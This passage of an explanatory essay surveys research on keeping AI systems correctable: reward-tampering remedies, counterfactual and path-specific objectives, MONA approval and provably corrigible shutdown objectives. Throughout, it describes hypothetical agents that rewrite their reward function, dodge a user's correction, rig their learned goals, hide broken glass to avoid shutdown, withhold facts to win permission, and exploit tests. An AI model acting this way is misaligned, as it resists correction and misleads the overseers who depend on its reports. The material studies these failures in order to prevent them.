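*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar result by restricting how an AI plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from an AI whose reward function $\Theta$ people may update. An ordinary learner adds up whatever rewards it will receive, including those from later versions of $\Theta$, so it can gain by rewriting the function. The remedy is to judge the whole future by the reward function in force at the time of planning,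 $k$:

$$\sum_{t > k} R(s_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

This isn't enough by itself. An AI that foresees an update also foresees that its later self will pursue something else. That is bad by its current standard, so it tries to prevent the update. The designer therefore also has to make the AI plan as if it would follow $\Theta_k$ forever.

In the paper's example, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing on the agent's path will correct the reward function as the agent passes. An ordinary learner changes its own settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn rewards. An agent that foresees the effect of the update walks around the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores future updates takes no detour, so it meets the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

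The AI's indifference depends on the assumptions that the reward function scores only the state of the world and that the function does not itself affect the world. The second assumption fails if, for instance, other people can read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the AI.

The drawback of these objectives is that an agent doesn't prepare for corrections it expects. If the supervisor will tell the warehouse robot at eleven to put the boxes back, the robot still spends the hour before that moving them out. Even if it knows exactly what she will say, it won't start with a job that would be useful either way.

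*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) generalises the approach. The AI learns a model of the real world but plans in an edited copy, where the designer has cut the links that would make certain events matter to the AI. Cutting every reward out of the copy makes the AI reliably indifferent but useless, so the difficulty is to cut no more than necessary.

### Corrections from a world the AI hasn't influenced

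An AI can plan for corrections without gaining from influencing them if it uses the corrections people would have given had it not acted. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an instruction in an envelope. If the AI must follow whatever somebody writes in the envelope during the next hour, it can write its own instruction. If it must instead follow what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

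"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" distinguishes two properties of a learning process. The process is unriggable if the AI can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but not choose. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. If the AI can secretly swap the goals "white wins" and "black wins" before the toss, it still has a one-half chance of ending up with each goal, but it now has to lose the game, which is much easier.

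The paper's main example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child with the banker's goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the doctor's goal. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a goal by picking a parent. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the value by 1 under either goal, since $10 - 1$ is more than 1.

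Armstrong and colleagues built this as a grid in which each step carries a penalty of 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the learner had walked straight to her. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual learner |
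|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row the ordinary learner knows what it would hear and avoids hearing it. The counterfactual learner uses the same knowledge and acts on the answer at once. (It is following a predicted instruction without asking, which is safe here only because its prediction is perfect.)

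The method leaves out whatever people learn from watching the AI. Suppose the supervisor has never thought about the lamps until she sees the robot squeeze between them and tells it to stop. She would not have given that order if nobody had switched the robot on, so an AI that follows only instructions it did not influence has no reason to obey. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this fault, and adds that such an AI might still interrogate people forcefully to find out what they would have wanted. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance.

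This loss is serious because people often discover what they want only when an AI does something they don't want. A safe comparison policy can recover part of what is lost. If the imagined robot drives cautiously past the lamps while the supervisor watches, she might think of them. But she still can't object to a mistake that only the real robot makes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a way to keep some real control. In their concert example, a human checks the identity of a random 1% of the guests the robot hasn't checked. The robot's reward for serving a drink counts only if a human has checked the guest, and it depends on whether the guest is really an adult. Since the robot can't tell whom the human will check, it does best by judging everyone honestly. This method suits facts the robot can't alter, such as age, but it doesn't protect a verdict the robot can influence, such as whether the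 supervisor thinks the aisle looks tidy.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining two methods. The AI would learn from uninfluenced feedback but plan as if nobody would ever change the learning process. If that process began to ignore important corrections, people could replace it, and the AI would have no reason to stop them.

### Leaving out effects that run through opinions

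An AI could also respond to people's real opinions but get no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and an AI could do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. If $Z$ is the delicate part, $a$ the AI's action and $\bar a$ a default action, the AI maximises

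$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. Everything else responds to what the AI really does.

This approach avoids the earlier dilemma, in which an impact penalty either rewards an AI for restraining people or lets it act through them. Suppose the warehouse robot could persuade a packer to throw out a lamp in its way. The calculation assumes the packer's opinions develop as if the robot had said nothing, so the lamp stays where it is in the calculation and the robot gains nothing by talking. The robot also gains nothing by hiding broken glass to keep the supervisor's good opinion. But it gets no credit for warning her about the glass, because the benefit of a warning also depends on changing her opinions.

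In a test world, an agent could take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushed the person. The path-specific agent took the long path because it calculated as though the person would stay put. This gave it no reason to push the person deliberately, but when Farquhar and colleagues made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path.

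They also simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw. Treating those tastes as delicate slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if its accidental influence is harmless. The researchers call this condition stability and don't know how to prove that it holds. The supervisor's judgment may not be stable. If she sees a robot take small risks every day, she may come to accept them, even if the robot never tries to persuade her.

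The calculation also needs a model of how people's opinions would have developed. Experiments can't supply this model without further assumptions, except for effects within a single time step.

### Approval in advance

Myopic Optimization with Non-Myopic Approval (MONA), which Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed in 2025, avoids modelling an uninfluenced world. According to Hudson, the AI looks only one step ahead and maximises a human's prediction of how valuable its action will be. The human considers long-term effects when making this prediction, so the AI doesn't have to.

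Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward for the time it spends sweeping the glass under a shelf, but gains 4 later because the supervisor doesn't find the glass and leaves the robot on. If the robot is trained on outcomes, sweeping earns it a net reward of 3. Under MONA, the overseer rates the sweeping when the robot does it, and the later 4 isn't counted. The robot then has no reason to hide the glass unless the overseer sees some merit in hiding it.

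The overseer can still correct a robot that looks only one step ahead. If she learns at eleven that driving between the lamps was a mistake, she can rate it lower the next day, and the robot has no reason to interfere with what she learns. But its reward depends on her foresight. It gets no reward for a good plan whose point she can't see, and it keeps its reward for a bad plan she approved. Training on hindsight ratings handles such plans better but gives the robot a reason to influence what she learns. A robot that looks one step ahead can also still gain by making a single action look better than it is.

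Hudson's transformation replaces the overseer's prediction with the AI's own. That lets the AI pursue plans the overseer wouldn't understand, but it also explains why the language models kept exploiting the tests.

### Guarantees that depend on the human

Removing an AI's reasons to resist correction doesn't ensure that people will correct it at the right time. Carey and Everitt (2023) addressed this with a condition called shutdown instructability, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates in three parts. Obedience means that the AI always shuts down when the human tells it to. Vigilance means that the human tells it to shut down whenever her observations give her reason to expect its action to turn out worse than a shutdown. Caution means that shutting down at once would do no harm on average. Together, these conditions guarantee that using the AI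 doesn't leave the human worse off on average.

Vigilance is the most important condition. In the earlier off-switch example, an obedient robot is worth 6 on average to a supervisor who can tell good plans from bad ones, but −2 to one who approves everything. Caution is also restrictive, since a car moving at speed on a motorway does not satisfy it.

Nayebi builds an AI meant to satisfy the obedience part, with five separate objectives in order of priority. They are waiting for permission, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task:

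$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the others. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and an irreversible action always costs at least 0.5 on the low-impact objective. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission loses 20 on the first objective. It could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 19 altogether. (Waiting already leaves the switch usable, so there is nothing to gain on that count.)

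For a single decision, Nayebi proves that this AI always waits for permission, never lies and leaves the switch alone. If the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a breach grows in proportion to the errors. With the weights above, if its learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01 and its planning falls short by no more than 0.01, the chance of a breach is at most 16%. The limit on the learned score's error has to hold for every possible course of events, including kinds the AI never met in training, so small average errors on familiar cases wouldn't be enough.

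The low-impact objective uses attainable utility, and its no-op baseline leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline includes no human corrections. On its own, this objective would count a shutdown as a large change, which is why Turner objected to comparing with the current state. The AI accepts shutdown because permission and the off-switch rank above low impact.

Requiring every statement the AI makes to be true also leaves a gap, because the AI can meet that requirement by saying nothing. A robot that asks "May I carry on?" without mentioning the broken lamp has not lied, but the supervisor may give permission she would have refused if she had known about the lamp.

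For longer tasks, Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit the same five objectives. If an attacker can rewrite them, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI will ever break the rules. Such a method would solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program will eventually stop, which no general method can do. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an AI that passes could still break the rules on the next step.
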